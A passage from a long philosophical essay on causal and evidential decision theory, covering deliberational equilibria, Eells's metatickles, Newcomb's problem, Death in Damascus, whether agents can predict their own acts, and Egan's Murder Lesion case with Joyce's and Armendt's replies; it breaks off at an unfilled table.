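At such an equilibrium, every act with a positive probability is worth the same. If the ride costs 0.1 and p is 0.4375, going to either city is worth 0.45. Here p is how likely the man thinks he is to go to Aleppo. It does not require him to use a device that sends him there with that probability, because setting off directly would be worth just as much to him. Harper suggested thinking of the probabilities as a default mixed act, meaning the best estimate of what the agent would do if forced to choose at that moment. Armendt describes the choice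 as breaking a tie.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent in this position has made a decision, and about whether a rational agent must reach equilibrium before acting, as James Joyce requires in his later defence of causal decision theory.

### Eells's argument from self-knowledge

Skyrms first used the model to examine a claim about evidential decision theory. Ellery Eells had argued in the early 1980s that V and U recommend the same act to an agent who reflects properly on its own reasons.

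Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem felt a tickle exactly when the predictor had put the million in the box. Once it noticed whether the tickle was there, the agent would learn nothing more about the million from its choice. Few agents have such a tickle, but Eells held that a rational agent always has something that serves the same purpose: knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this a metatickle.

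The argument starts from the assumption that some common cause explains why the forecast and the choice go together. It might be a feature of the agent's character that the predictor has detected. As Armendt summarises Eells's first premise, a rational agent's choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and its deliberation, and the agent knows this. The common cause can therefore affect the choice only by affecting what the agent believes and wants. Let C be the proposition that the common cause is present, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Then, for any act A,

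P(A|T and C) = P(A|T and not C)

An agent that knows T gives it probability 1, so A is independent of C for that agent. Independence is symmetric, so learning that it is doing A would not change the agent's probability for C. If the act was evidence about the million only through C, it is no longer evidence about the million. P(S|A) then equals P(S) for every state S, so V equals U, and both are higher for taking both boxes.

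Eells also had to assume that the common cause does not change the agent's decision rule. If the cause made some people follow V and others U, two people with the same beliefs and desires might choose differently, and the choice would still be evidence of the cause. Khan (2023) reports in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* that Eells thought the agent would believe this kind of influence too small to matter.

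Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, counts Paul Horwich among the critics who found gaps, unstated assumptions and idealisations in the argument. David Lewis, who made a criticism of this kind, accepted that a fully rational agent who knows its own mind could not face a Newcomb problem, but he held that a theory of decision should also guide people who are only partly rational. Such people may be unable to tell how strong their desires are before acting, or may be moved by something other than beliefs and desires. Huttegger replies that one can reasonably compare two theories in their best versions, for agents who can supply the beliefs and desires that each theory requires. This reply is fair, but it means that the argument does not help an agent who knows that it lacks this self-knowledge.

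### Stuck between one box and two

Eells had not explained how deliberation produces the self-knowledge, even for an ideal agent. Skyrms supplied a model in which q, now the agent's probability of taking both boxes, rises when V(both boxes) is greater than V(one box) and falls when V(both boxes) is smaller.

Let g be the amount by which the probability of the million given one box exceeds its probability given both boxes. In Newcomb's problem,

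V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000g − 1,000

With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, g is 0.8. If the probabilities of the states given the acts stay fixed during deliberation, V stays 799,000 higher for taking one box than for taking both, and the agent becomes certain that it will take one box.

To represent Eells's idea, Skyrms let g shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act, since an agent that is certain what it will do has presumably finished learning about its own reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that g = 3.2q(1 − q), which is 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided and 0 when it is certain. An agent that starts evenly divided moves towards one box, as before, but g falls as it approaches certainty. The two acts have equal V when g = 0.001, and the process stops there, at a q of about 0.0003. If q were any lower, taking both boxes would have the higher V,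 and q would rise again.

The agent therefore ends up about 99.97% confident that it will take one box. In Skyrms's words, it is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes certain of taking both boxes only if it starts out more than about 99.97% confident that it will do so. The exact figures depend on the formula for g, but the two tying points exist for any continuous g that is above 0.001 in the middle and falls to zero at both ends.

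Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, responded with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act. Late in deliberation the agent avoids remaining undecided, and Eells argued that it would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that evidential decision theory evaluates acts only by the agent's beliefs and desires about their outcomes, so a theory that includes urgency is a new theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency would favor two boxes, because an agent in a hurry that is 99.97% confident of taking one box might well take it.

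### Agreement on the wrong act

Sobel was willing to grant that deliberation removes the correlation between acts and states. He denied that this would be enough, because V and U might agree only after deliberation had led the agent to the wrong act.

His example was again the man in the cinema who thinks that a hidden signal will send him to the lobby only if there is popcorn. V is 9 for going and −0.02 for staying, so a man who deliberates by V becomes more confident that he will go. This makes him more confident that there is popcorn, and so more inclined to go, until he is nearly certain of both. If his act then stops being evidence about the popcorn, V and U agree, since going is best by either standard for someone who is nearly sure there is popcorn.

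A man who instead deliberates by U from the same starting point stays in his seat, still nearly sure that there is no popcorn. The two men have the same evidence about the vendor and the screen, yet they now have opposite opinions about whether popcorn is for sale.

Eells later denied that this was a genuine counterexample. The case does depend on the man's low initial probability of going, but Sobel needed only one starting point from which V and U lead to different acts.

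### The Nice Demon

Skyrms's 1990 theorem extends the doubt to any model in which an undecided agent becomes certain of one act, whatever rule it uses. Once the agent is certain, V is undefined for the other acts, so Skyrms asked whether V equals U in the limit as the agent approaches certainty.

He placed two restrictions on the model. The probabilities of the states given the acts must change continuously, since otherwise one could make V and U agree by having these probabilities jump at the last moment. The model must also be coherent, meaning that it never leads the agent to accept a finite set of bets that each look fair or favorable at the time but together guarantee a loss. The theorem is that no model satisfying both restrictions makes V and U coincide in the limit from every coherent starting point.

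The proof uses the Nice Demon, with an agent that is certain the prediction is right and 90% confident that it will choose the small prize. Coherence requires the agent to stay certain of the prediction, so V stays at 1 for the small prize and 2 for the large one, and these are also its limits. But U ends at 1 and 0 if the agent settles on the small prize, and at 0 and 2 if it settles on the large one, so it doesn't match the limits of V in either case.

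The theorem proves less than it may seem to in one respect. If the agent ends up with the large prize, V and U assign different values to the small one but still rank the prizes in the same order. That could satisfy someone who only wanted V and U to agree about what to do.

But agents who follow V and U do not both end up there. V is higher for the large prize throughout, so an agent who follows V moves towards it. For an agent who follows U, the Darwin rule raises the probability of the small prize from 0.9 to 0.976 in one round, and later rounds raise it to 1. The two agents therefore really do disagree about what to do. This case is awkward for causal decision theory because the agent who follows V gets twice as much and neither prize is dominant.

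Skyrms acknowledged that the theorem might not be decisive. Defenders of Eells's programme could say that the right kind of rational agent would never have the initial probabilities that the proof requires. The proof also depends on a demon who is certain to be right. If the demon is right 99% of the time, the probability that the choice and the prediction differ starts above zero, and the argument from coherence no longer shows that it must stay fixed.

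### Letting the correlation fade

Huttegger argues that Skyrms's agent gets stuck in Newcomb's problem because it stops thinking too early. When V is the same for both acts, the acts are still evidence about the million, so the agent can still learn about its own reasons. Skyrms had made the correlation between the act and the million depend on how certain the agent was of its choice, whereas Huttegger lets it fade as the agent deliberates, whatever the agent's act probabilities are.

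The agent still shifts probability towards the act with the higher V, while the probability of the million given one box and its probability given both boxes move towards each other. Once these two probabilities are equal, they stay equal.

With a 90% predictor, V is at first higher for taking one box, and the agent becomes more inclined to do so. But the gap g keeps shrinking, and once it is below 0.001, V is higher for taking both. The agent then becomes more inclined to take both boxes, and eventually certain that it will. Huttegger shows that this holds for a wide range of rules, because it depends only on the directions in which the probabilities move. Skyrms's agent gets stuck, but if its two conditional probabilities move even slightly closer together, V is again higher for taking both boxes and deliberation resumes.

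In the simplest version, Huttegger makes the two probabilities of the million add up to 1. Both then converge to one half, so the agent ends with even odds on the million. This is an odd belief for an agent that has decided to take both boxes, but Huttegger treats it as a by-product of the simplification. When the two probabilities can vary separately, the agent still takes both boxes, and one can also assume that it becomes certain the opaque box is empty.

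The agent's return towards taking both boxes may be slow. Suppose that each round of reflection halves g, starting from 0.8, and that the logarithm of the agent's odds on taking both boxes changes each round in proportion to the difference in V. The agent leans further towards one box for ten rounds. V then favors both boxes, but never by more than 1,000, whereas it initially favored one box by 799,000. The agent needs 1,600 rounds in all to get back to its starting odds. Huttegger's result concerns an ideal agent with unlimited time, so an agent with a deadline could follow the same rules and still take one box.

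The more serious assumption is that reflection removes the correlation. Huttegger expects this of an agent that acts "with integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts as correct. The assumption fails if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent can find out by reflection. Huttegger describes such an agent as being of two minds, with one part of its decision-making hidden from the other, but does not call it irrational.

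In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the agent has good reason to think this is its situation. It knows that the predictor is usually right but has no idea how. If it assumed that reflection had uncovered everything the predictor used, it would be ignoring its best evidence about the predictor. The result therefore covers fewer cases than a defender of evidential decision theory would want, and Huttegger presents it as a partial reconciliation. He adds that a causal decision theorist whose choice still correlates with the state after full reflection is in the same uncomfortable position, though taking both boxes still has the higher U.

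An agent that knew Huttegger's theorem would know in advance that it was going to take both boxes. By the argument about foreseeable changes of opinion, it should then be certain of this from the start. Skyrms's ratifiability lemma already required this certainty of an agent with enough self-knowledge.

### Death in Damascus again

Khan applied Huttegger's model to an asymmetric version of the Damascus case, in which survival is worth 10, death 0, and fleeing to Aleppo costs 1:

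| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent stays, and f the probability that he is there given that the agent flees. Then V(stay) is 10s and V(flee) is 9 − 10f, so the two acts are tied when

s + f = 0.9

In Newcomb's problem the acts are tied when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.001. Reflection reduces the difference to zero, so the agent must pass the tie. In the Damascus case the tie depends on the sum of the two probabilities, which reflection leaves unchanged if they move towards each other at the same speed. Khan considers this the most plausible assumption. One could instead hold one probability fixed and change only the other, but both reflect Death's reliability as a predictor, so there is no good reason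 to trust one more than the other.

On this assumption, the initial sum of s and f determines which act the agent becomes certain of. If Death is right 99% of the time, s is 0.01 and f is 0.99, which add up to 1. V is higher for staying, at 0.1, than for fleeing, at −0.9. Both probabilities move to 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and the agent becomes certain that it will stay. If s were 0.2 and f were 0.6, both would move to 0.4, where fleeing would be worth 5 and staying 4, and the agent would become certain that it will flee. Deliberation never crosses the set of points at which the acts tie, which Khan calls the plane of indifference.

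An agent that deliberates by U with fixed conditional probabilities ends up undecided instead. Khan uses Joyce's version of causal decision theory as the standard of comparison and reports that it prescribes a mixed act of fleeing with probability 0.474. The payoffs in the table and an accuracy of 99%, however, give about 0.449. The acts are tied when the probability that Death is in Aleppo is 0.45, so if x is the probability of fleeing, 0.01 + 0.98x = 0.45. Khan's argument does not depend on which figure is right.

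The evidential agent would arrive at the same mixture only if its two conditional probabilities approached each other at unequal speeds and met at exactly 0.45 just when its probability of fleeing had the required value. Khan regards such agreement as forced. Even then, nothing would keep the agent at that value. Once both conditional probabilities are 0.45, each act is worth 4.5 whatever the agent expects to do, so every act probability is an equilibrium. Khan notes that slight changes to the rule can disturb such a line of equilibria. In *Structural Stability in Causal Decision Theory*, Greg Lauro and Huttegger (2020) call this kind of sensitivity structural instability. They argue that where it occurs, the decision problem does not determine certain general features of how deliberation will go.

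Khan's comparison does not treat the two agents quite equally, because the evidential agent comes to believe that its choice is no evidence about where Death is, while the causal agent continues to believe that it is. If reflection removed the correlation for both, the causal agent would also arrive at a probability of 0.5 that Death is in Aleppo. U would then be 5 for staying and 4 for fleeing, so the causal agent would stay too. The two theories would agree, but only because the agent no longer believed that Death could predict its choice.

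## Whether a deliberating agent can predict its own choice, 1977 to the present

Every calculation of U in the Damascus case has used p, the man's own probability that he will go to Aleppo. Some philosophers hold that he cannot, or should not, have this probability while he is still deciding. If they are right, the reversals come from including a probability that does not belong in the calculation.

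Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, stated the principle that an adequate model of a decision contains no probabilities for the acts among which the agent is choosing, apart from trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. Spohn thought nearly everyone would find it absurd to have a probability for something one can do or not do as one pleases. He took a person's statement that he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter as a prediction about the weather, the fashion and whatever else might make shorts worth wearing.

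The principle also rules out some probabilities for states. If an event E is more likely given act A than given its absence, the agent's probability for E fixes its probability for A:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

Suppose the man in Damascus thinks it 34% likely that Death's book lists Aleppo. He gives that entry probability 0.9 if he goes to Aleppo and 0.1 if he stays, so p, his probability of going, must be (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8, or 0.3. Because his unconditional probability for the entry determines p, a model that leaves out p must leave out that probability too, and U cannot be calculated without it.

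Isaac Levi gave the view its slogan, that deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes the weak thesis that an agent must regard each of its options as something it may yet do from the strong thesis that it should assign its options no probabilities at all. Both apply only to the present choice, so the agent may predict what it will choose next week, and other people may predict what it will choose now. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues for a similar limit on Spohn's principle.

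Levi also used the thesis to criticize Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium. The theorem's common prior over combinations of actions gives each player a probability for their own action, which the strong thesis rules out.

### Bets on one's own act

Decision theorists often measure a probability by the odds at which someone will bet. If an agent would pay up to £70 for a ticket that pays £100 in case of rain, its probability of rain is 0.7. Spohn argued that the method breaks down when the bet is on the agent's own choice:

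1. If an agent has a probability for a proposition, that probability shows in the odds at which it will bet on the proposition.
2. An agent choosing between acts accepts or refuses a bet on one of them because of the sum it stands to gain, whatever the odds.
3. So the agent has no probability for its own act.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) illustrates step 2 with two bets. Suppose act A is worth 4 less to the agent than act B. A ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if the agent does A is worth buying, because the net gain of 5 makes A the better act, and the agent can then do it. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 if the agent does A is not worth buying, because the net gain of 2 is less than the 4 lost by doing A instead of B. The price is two-thirds of the payout in both cases, so no single betting rate fits both responses.

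Rabinowicz points out that this reasoning assumes the agent is sure it will do A once it has bought the first ticket. One can repair the reasoning by assuming only that the agent will probably do A. The offer of the bet then raises the agent's probability of doing A, so the bet cannot measure what that probability was before the offer.

Betting is a faulty way to measure a probability when the bet itself changes that probability, and this can happen even when nobody doubts that the probability exists. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if a million dollars depended on it. Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, likewise held that ordinary wagers cannot elicit an agent's probabilities for its own acts, which makes those probabilities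 hard to measure but not incoherent.

Rabinowicz even designed a wager that would not interfere. The agent agrees to a price and a payout without knowing whether it will have to buy the bet or sell it. Suppose its probability of doing A is 0.3 and the payout is 100. At a price of 40, buying is worth −10 and selling 10, and at a price of 20 the values are reversed. Neither side has an expected loss only when the price is 30. An agent that judges a gamble by its lowest expected utility, over all the probabilities it might assign to having to buy, will therefore agree at 30 and at no other price. The wager works only if the agent has no idea which side it will get and follows this cautious rule. Rabinowicz notes that an agent following Levi's own rule for such situations would refuse the wager at any price. Still, the wager shows that an act probability could in principle make a difference to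 betting.

The betting argument works better against people who define belief by betting. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) attributes such a definition to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 treated a degree of belief as a disposition to choose some gambles over others. For Ramsey, a bet on one's own present act only adds a prize to that act, so it does not measure belief. But Hájek's example is a reason to doubt the definition, since his confidence that he will sleep seems real without the bet.

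### Certainty and what counts as an option

Levi used a bet for another purpose. Suppose an agent prefers act a to act b, and someone offers it a ticket that pays 100 if it does a. The agent now has four options, because it can do either act with or without the ticket. At any price below 100, its best option is to buy the ticket and do a. Its highest acceptable price is therefore 100, which on the betting measure means that it is certain to do a. Levi's argument then runs as follows:

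1. An agent that has probabilities for its options must be certain that it will choose one of the best.
2. An act that the agent is certain it will not perform is not one of its options.
3. So every option it has is one of the best, and a rule of choice can never tell it to reject anything.
4. Rules of choice must sometimes reject an option. So the agent should not have probabilities for its options.

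Rabinowicz objected to how Levi reached step 1. An agent may be willing to buy the ticket and do a, yet unwilling to buy it if there is any doubt that it will then do a. A driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate together, but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi replied that buying the ticket and doing a is a single option, which the agent can be sure of carrying out if it chooses it. An agent that considers the ticket separately is not deliberating about a. This answers Rabinowicz for decisions made all at once. However, Levi also says that his argument is conditional on equating probabilities with betting rates, so anyone who rejected that equation in Spohn's argument can reject it here.

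Step 1 is doubtful in any case. Hájek observes that a rational agent can have evidence that it sometimes chooses badly. Even an agent certain that it will choose one of the best options may not yet know which options are best, and it deliberates to find out. Skyrms's ratifiability lemma gave one-boxing a probability of zero only on the assumption that the agent already knew how it would choose.

Step 2 depends on what an option is. Hájek can be certain that he will order red wine and still be able to order white. But when Levi calls an act an option, he means that it is compatible with everything the agent takes for granted, not that the agent is able to do it. He thinks there is no point in deliberating about an act that is incompatible with what the agent takes for granted.

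In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) offers a good reason to reject that restriction. She distinguishes being certain of an outcome from being unable to affect it. Someone with a genetic condition may have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness whatever they do, so they are uncertain of the outcome but have nothing to decide. Another person may trust a close friend's confident prediction that they will adopt a child, and accept it before seeing for themselves why they should adopt. They are certain of the outcome, yet it still depends on their decision, and they don't need to forget the prediction as they come to see the reasons for adopting.

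In Hieronymi's main cases, people predict that they will do what they also have good reason to do. The man in Damascus, by contrast, would have a strong reason to stay if a trusted friend told him that he would go to Aleppo. In general, someone can be certain about a choice and still make it, but this man cannot remain certain and also follow U.

### Whether act probabilities are idle

Spohn's other argument does not mention bets:

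1. A choice depends on what the agent thinks each act would lead to, and on how much it would like the results.
2. Neither of these depends on how likely the agent is to perform the act.
3. So act probabilities play no part in choosing, and a model of choice should leave them out.

In Spohn's words, the agent chooses the act it likes most, "be its probability as it may".

Rabinowicz and Hájek both ask why an agent should have to give up a probability for its own choice just because that probability is idle. The agent may have formed it yesterday, from evidence that it still has. Starting to deliberate does not discredit that evidence, and on the usual view only new evidence should change an agent's probabilities. The agent would also have to give up other probabilities. Suppose Hájek is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes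 to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either.

Rabinowicz adds that act probabilities can be useful. They let an agent spend less time on an unattractive option it is unlikely to take, and changes in them explain why the man in Damascus wavers. Spohn replied in private correspondence that this treats decision theory as a theory of the process of deliberation, which he called "something entirely different".

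Joyce agreed with Spohn that act probabilities do not justify a choice, but thought that they help explain how an agent brings its acts about. He argued that an agent that sees an act as under its control is certain that it will perform the act if it decides to. If the agent also assigns a probability to deciding to perform it, it must have a probability for the act. Liu and Price answer that the agent can be certain of the act given the decision without assigning the decision any probability.

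For causal decision theory, however, step 2 is false in the unstable cases. It is true of V, which stays the same whatever p is, but U depends on the man's unconditional opinion about the book, which varies with p. So, as Hájek notes, causal expected utilities are undefined without act probabilities when the agent's acts are correlated with the states. Spohn preferred a model, proposed by Peter Fishburn, that uses only probabilities given each act. Spohn's argument is sound for that model, but it gives a causal decision theorist no independent reason to adopt the model.

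### Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy

If act probabilities affect the recommendation, it matters what the agent may base them on. In 2007 Joyce proposed that a free agent, while deliberating, need not match its beliefs about its present acts to its prior evidence about what it will do. He called this the evidential autonomy thesis. Under this thesis, a man who has travelled on three mornings in ten could set that record aside this morning, but not the evidence that Death's book is 90% accurate, because that evidence is not about how likely he is to go.

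Joyce, like the philosopher David Velleman, holds that beliefs about one's own decisions can be self-fulfilling. In Joyce's model, an agent decides to do something by becoming certain that it has decided to, so any increase in its confidence is evidence for that increase.

Liu and Price ask when this freedom begins. They imagine a coin with "This face has come up" written on each face. The sentence that shows after the toss will be true, but that doesn't justify ignoring evidence about the result beforehand. They suggest that the thesis makes most sense if it applies during the act of choosing.

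The thesis may also leave act probabilities too free to guide a choice. If the man may believe what he likes about himself, he can set p at 0.1 and calculate 0.82 for Aleppo, or set it at 0.9 and calculate 0.82 for Damascus. His choice would then rest on an opinion he had adopted for no reason. Joyce's model prevents this by requiring the agent's confidence in an act to rise and fall with how good the act looks. At 0.1 Aleppo looks better, so the man's confidence in going there must rise. Only 0.5 is stable. The requirement constrains him much less in the variant with a physician who has gone where she expects him to be. He ends up nearly certain of going to whichever city he leaned towards at the start, and evidential autonomy seems to let him start anywhere.

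The Damascus case also challenges Joyce's reason for the thesis. As the man becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he gains a reason to stay, so his belief is self-fulfilling only if he stops deliberating and acts on it. The argument for exempting such beliefs from ordinary evidence is therefore weakest when the choice is unstable.

Liu and Price think Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Levi counts a belief as a prediction only if it rests on ordinary evidence, whereas Joyce includes the growing confidence that is part of forming an intention. Both accept that deliberation replaces the usual evidence. Liu and Price explain this by comparing it with belief. Someone asked whether they believe it is raining considers the weather rather than their own mind, and someone asked what they are about to do normally considers what to do. Liu and Price had used the same idea in *Heart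 of DARCness* (2018) to defend a core of Levi's thesis.

Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and Prediction*, also argues that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. That version, as she introduces it, forbids a deliberating agent to take into account evidence about what it is likely to do, whereas Hájek attacks the claim that the agent cannot rationally have a probability for the act.

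A ban on using such evidence is easier to defend than a ban on having the probability, but in the Damascus case it would make the man ignore information about where Death will be. His leaning towards one city, whether one calls it a belief or an intention, is his best evidence of what the book lists.

### Death in Damascus without act probabilities

Suppose that Levi is right. The man still has probabilities for the book's entries given each city, since the strong thesis forbids only unconditional probabilities for acts. Several of the earlier calculations therefore survive:

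| | Aleppo | Damascus | Needs p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal expected utility, U | 0.9 − 0.8p | 0.1 + 0.8p | yes |
| Evidential expected utility, V | 0.1 | 0.1 | no |
| Causal expected utility given Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 | no |
| Causal expected utility given Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 | no |

The test of ratifiability uses only the last two rows, so the man can still work out that neither city is ratifiable. Dominance reasoning also still works, because it uses no probabilities. An agent in Newcomb's problem can see that taking both boxes brings £1,000 more whatever the predictor forecast.

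Under the strong thesis, U is still defined when the agent's choice is no evidence about the states, as when a traveller wonders whether it will rain on the road. But U then equals V and the ranking could not have changed with p, so there was no instability in these cases. The thesis leaves U undefined in Damascus, where the ranking does change with p.

Whether the Damascus case is now stable depends on the theory. Levi accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. These theories give the man a stable answer, since the cities tie, or he should stay if the ride has any cost. A causal decision theorist would find this method hard to accept, because it also favors taking one box when Newcomb's problem specifies the predictor's accuracy for each choice. Levi denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem, because its usual description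 gives the probability of each choice given the prediction. To calculate the probability of each prediction given the choice, the agent also needs a probability for the prediction, and that fixes the probabilities of his own acts. This objection, like Jeffrey's similar one, does not apply when the problem directly gives the predictor's accuracy for each choice.

The case leaves out information that causal decision theory requires. The story gives the probability of each entry given each city, but calculating U requires the unconditional probability of each entry. One cannot simply add the missing figure. If the clerk who has seen the book convinced the man that there was a 34% chance that it listed Aleppo, his p would again be 0.3. Under the strong thesis, he would have to give up either the 34% figure or his view of Death's accuracy before he could deliberate.

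The reversals can also return between decisions. Once the man has decided on Aleppo, he is no longer deliberating, so Levi allows him to predict that he will go. Damascus then looks better, which gives him a reason to reopen the question if there is still time. If he then decided on Damascus, he would have the same reason to reconsider. Liu and Price accept that act probabilities can enter a longer deliberation in this way, after the agent forms an intention at one step and before it reconsiders at the next. Levi's thesis would thus remove the intermediate values of p, including 0.5, where the man can settle in Skyrms's model. It would leave only the two extremes, and at each he would prefer to be going to the other city.

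## Egan's counterexample and Joyce's reply, 2007 to 2019

Causal decision theorists who reject Levi's thesis can use act probabilities to calculate U, but they must then defend what U recommends at each value of p. In Death in Damascus the advice seems odd but not clearly wrong, because neither city is a better choice than the other. Andy Egan proposed cases in which one of the two acts looks foolish, and argued that causal decision theory recommends that act.

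Egan had converted to causal decision theory, but by the time he wrote *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2005), he thought its problems were fatal and wished he had another theory to offer. The paper appeared in print in 2007, and much of the later work on instability responds to it.

### Murder Lesion

Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. If she hits him, things will go very well for her. If she misses, they will go very badly, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. If she doesn't shoot, life will go on tolerably. Mary has practised at a shooting range and thinks if she shot, she would very probably hit. But she knows of a brain lesion that makes people more likely to attempt murder and spoils their aim. Most people who shoot have the lesion, so most of them miss.

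Egan valued the three outcomes at 10, −10 and 0. He assumed only that Mary's probability that she would hit if she shot is above one half, but is below one half conditional on her shooting. U uses the unconditional probability, so shooting has a positive U and causal decision theory recommends it. Egan thought this was irrational. In his view, a person with two options should not choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome, unless the payoffs make the gamble worthwhile.

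Evidential decision theory implies that Mary should not shoot, but Egan did not accept the theory. He thought it wrongly implied that people should not smoke in cases like Fisher's, where smoking is only a symptom of whatever causes the cancer. On a satisfactory theory, it would be permissible to smoke in those cases but not for Mary to shoot.

Joyce (2012) gave the story exact numbers in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. In his version, 20% of the population have the lesion. Eight in ten people with it can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only one in ten people without it can, and they always hit. Mary knows only that she is a random member of this population.

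| | Mary has the lesion | Mary lacks the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Her starting probabilities follow from these rates:

P(shoot) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24

P(lesion|shoot) = 0.16/0.24 = 2/3

P(lesion|refrain) = 0.04/0.76 = 1/19, or about 0.053

Her choice cannot affect whether she has the lesion, so having it and lacking it can serve as the states:

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

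U(refrain) = 0

At the start, then, U favors shooting by 2. But two-thirds of the people who shoot miss, and V(shoot) is −16.7.

Joyce pointed out that the case is an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus and differs little from older examples. Richter had used similar examples against causal decision theory in the 1980s.

### Joyce's two principles

Joyce accepted the calculation but denied that Mary should act on it. He thought Egan had conflated two principles. The first is that an agent should always evaluate acts by the U she gets from her current probabilities. The second, which Joyce called Full Information, is that she should act on that evaluation only if those probabilities reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

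He illustrated the difference with a blackjack player who has not looked at one of her cards. She should ask for another card if her total is 16 or less and stop if it is 17 or more. She calculates a 40% chance that she has at least 17, so asking for another card has the higher expected payoff. The calculation is correct, but it would be foolish to act on it when she could look at her card first without penalty.

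In Joyce's view, Mary also has evidence she has not yet used, namely the result of her own calculation. When she finds that U(shoot) is 2, she learns something about what she is likely to do, and therefore about whether she has the lesion.

This reasoning needs two assumptions. One is that when Mary learns that an act has the higher U, she becomes more confident that she will do it, unless she is already certain that she will. Joyce based this on Mary's view of herself as a free agent who does what she thinks best. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, restates it as a demand for consistency. At the start Mary thinks shooting is best but is only 24% confident that she will shoot, so she is only 24% confident that she will maximise U. If she takes herself to be rational, she cannot keep these beliefs.

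The other assumption is that learning the value of U(shoot) always changes Mary's probability for the lesion, unless the value is 0. Joyce argued that versions of the case without this feature are harmless. Suppose a chance device in Mary's brain gives her the lesion at the moment of choice, with a probability of 20% whatever she has been thinking. She can then become certain that she will shoot without becoming more confident that she has the lesion. Shooting gives her a 20% chance of −30 and an 80% chance of 10, which is a good bet on these utilities.

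### The only resting point

The two principles and the second assumption determine where Mary's deliberation can end.

1. Because she gets 10 without the lesion and −30 with it, U(shoot) = 10 − 40 × P(lesion).
2. Under Full Information, she may act only when learning the current value of U(shoot) would no longer change P(lesion).
3. By the second assumption, learning that value changes P(lesion) unless the value is 0.
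4. So she may act only when U(shoot) = 0, which requires P(lesion) = 0.25.

Refraining is always worth 0, so the two acts tie. Therefore, in any state of belief where Mary has used all her free information, the theory ranks neither act above the other.

The first assumption explains how she gets there. When she finds that shooting is worth 2, she becomes more confident that she will shoot, and so more confident that she has the lesion, which lowers the value of shooting. Under the Darwin rule, with utilities measured from −30, her first revision raises P(shoot) from 0.24 to 0.252 and lowers U(shoot) to about 1.7. If she had started too confident of shooting, her confidence would have fallen and the value of shooting would have risen.

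The derivation fixes P(lesion) but not P(shoot). If the probabilities of the lesion given each act stay at 2/3 and 1/19, then

P(lesion) = 2/3 × P(shoot) + 1/19 × [1 − P(shoot)]

and setting this equal to 0.25 gives P(shoot) = 9/28, or about 0.32. The conditional utilities confirm it. On the supposition that Mary shoots, shooting is worth 10 − 40 × 2/3, or −16.7. On the supposition that she refrains, it is worth 10 − 40/19, or 7.9. Weighted by 9/28 and 19/28, these figures cancel exactly. They also show that neither act is ratifiable, since refraining is worth 0 on either supposition.

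Mary cannot hold all the figures in the story fixed while she deliberates. If she also kept the rates of shooting at 80% with the lesion and 10% without it, her probability of shooting would have to stay at 0.24. Jeffrey complained of this kind of excess information in Newcomb problems. At P(shoot) = 9/28, she must think that people in her position shoot six times in seven if they have the lesion and once in seven if they do not. If she instead kept the 80% and 10% and let the other two figures change, P(shoot) would settle at 0.275. P(lesion) is 0.25 in both cases.

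Joyce concluded that a fully informed Mary may either shoot or refrain, although whichever she chooses, she will then think the other would have been better. He also thought it a mistake to refrain straightaway, because an agent who does so ignores free evidence just as one who shoots straightaway does.

Joyce blamed Newcomb's problem for the impression that causal decision theory depends only on the agent's initial opinions. Suppose that missing Alfred were worth 1 instead of −30. U(shoot) would then be 10 − 9 × P(lesion), which is positive whatever P(lesion) is. Mary could act on her first calculation because no later information would change the ranking. Causal decision theorists worked mostly on problems of this kind, and Joyce thought this had led them to speak as if the first calculation were always final.

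### Armendt's simpler reply

Armendt thought causal decision theory could answer Egan without Full Information. The theory recommends the act with the highest U on the agent's current beliefs. When Mary thinks she probably lacks the lesion, it recommends shooting, which is the right advice for someone with those beliefs. Once she inclines towards shooting and comes to think she probably has the lesion, it recommends refraining. Egan objects that Mary would be shooting while confidently expecting to miss, but by then the theory no longer recommends shooting. In Armendt's view, Egan took advice based on Mary's earlier beliefs and judged it by her later ones.

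Joyce and Armendt agree about the resting point and about the value of U at every stage before it. They disagree about whether Mary may act on U before she reaches the resting point. With the conditional probabilities fixed, their advice is as follows:

| P(shoot) | P(lesion) | U(shoot) | Armendt's advice | Joyce's advice if thinking is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
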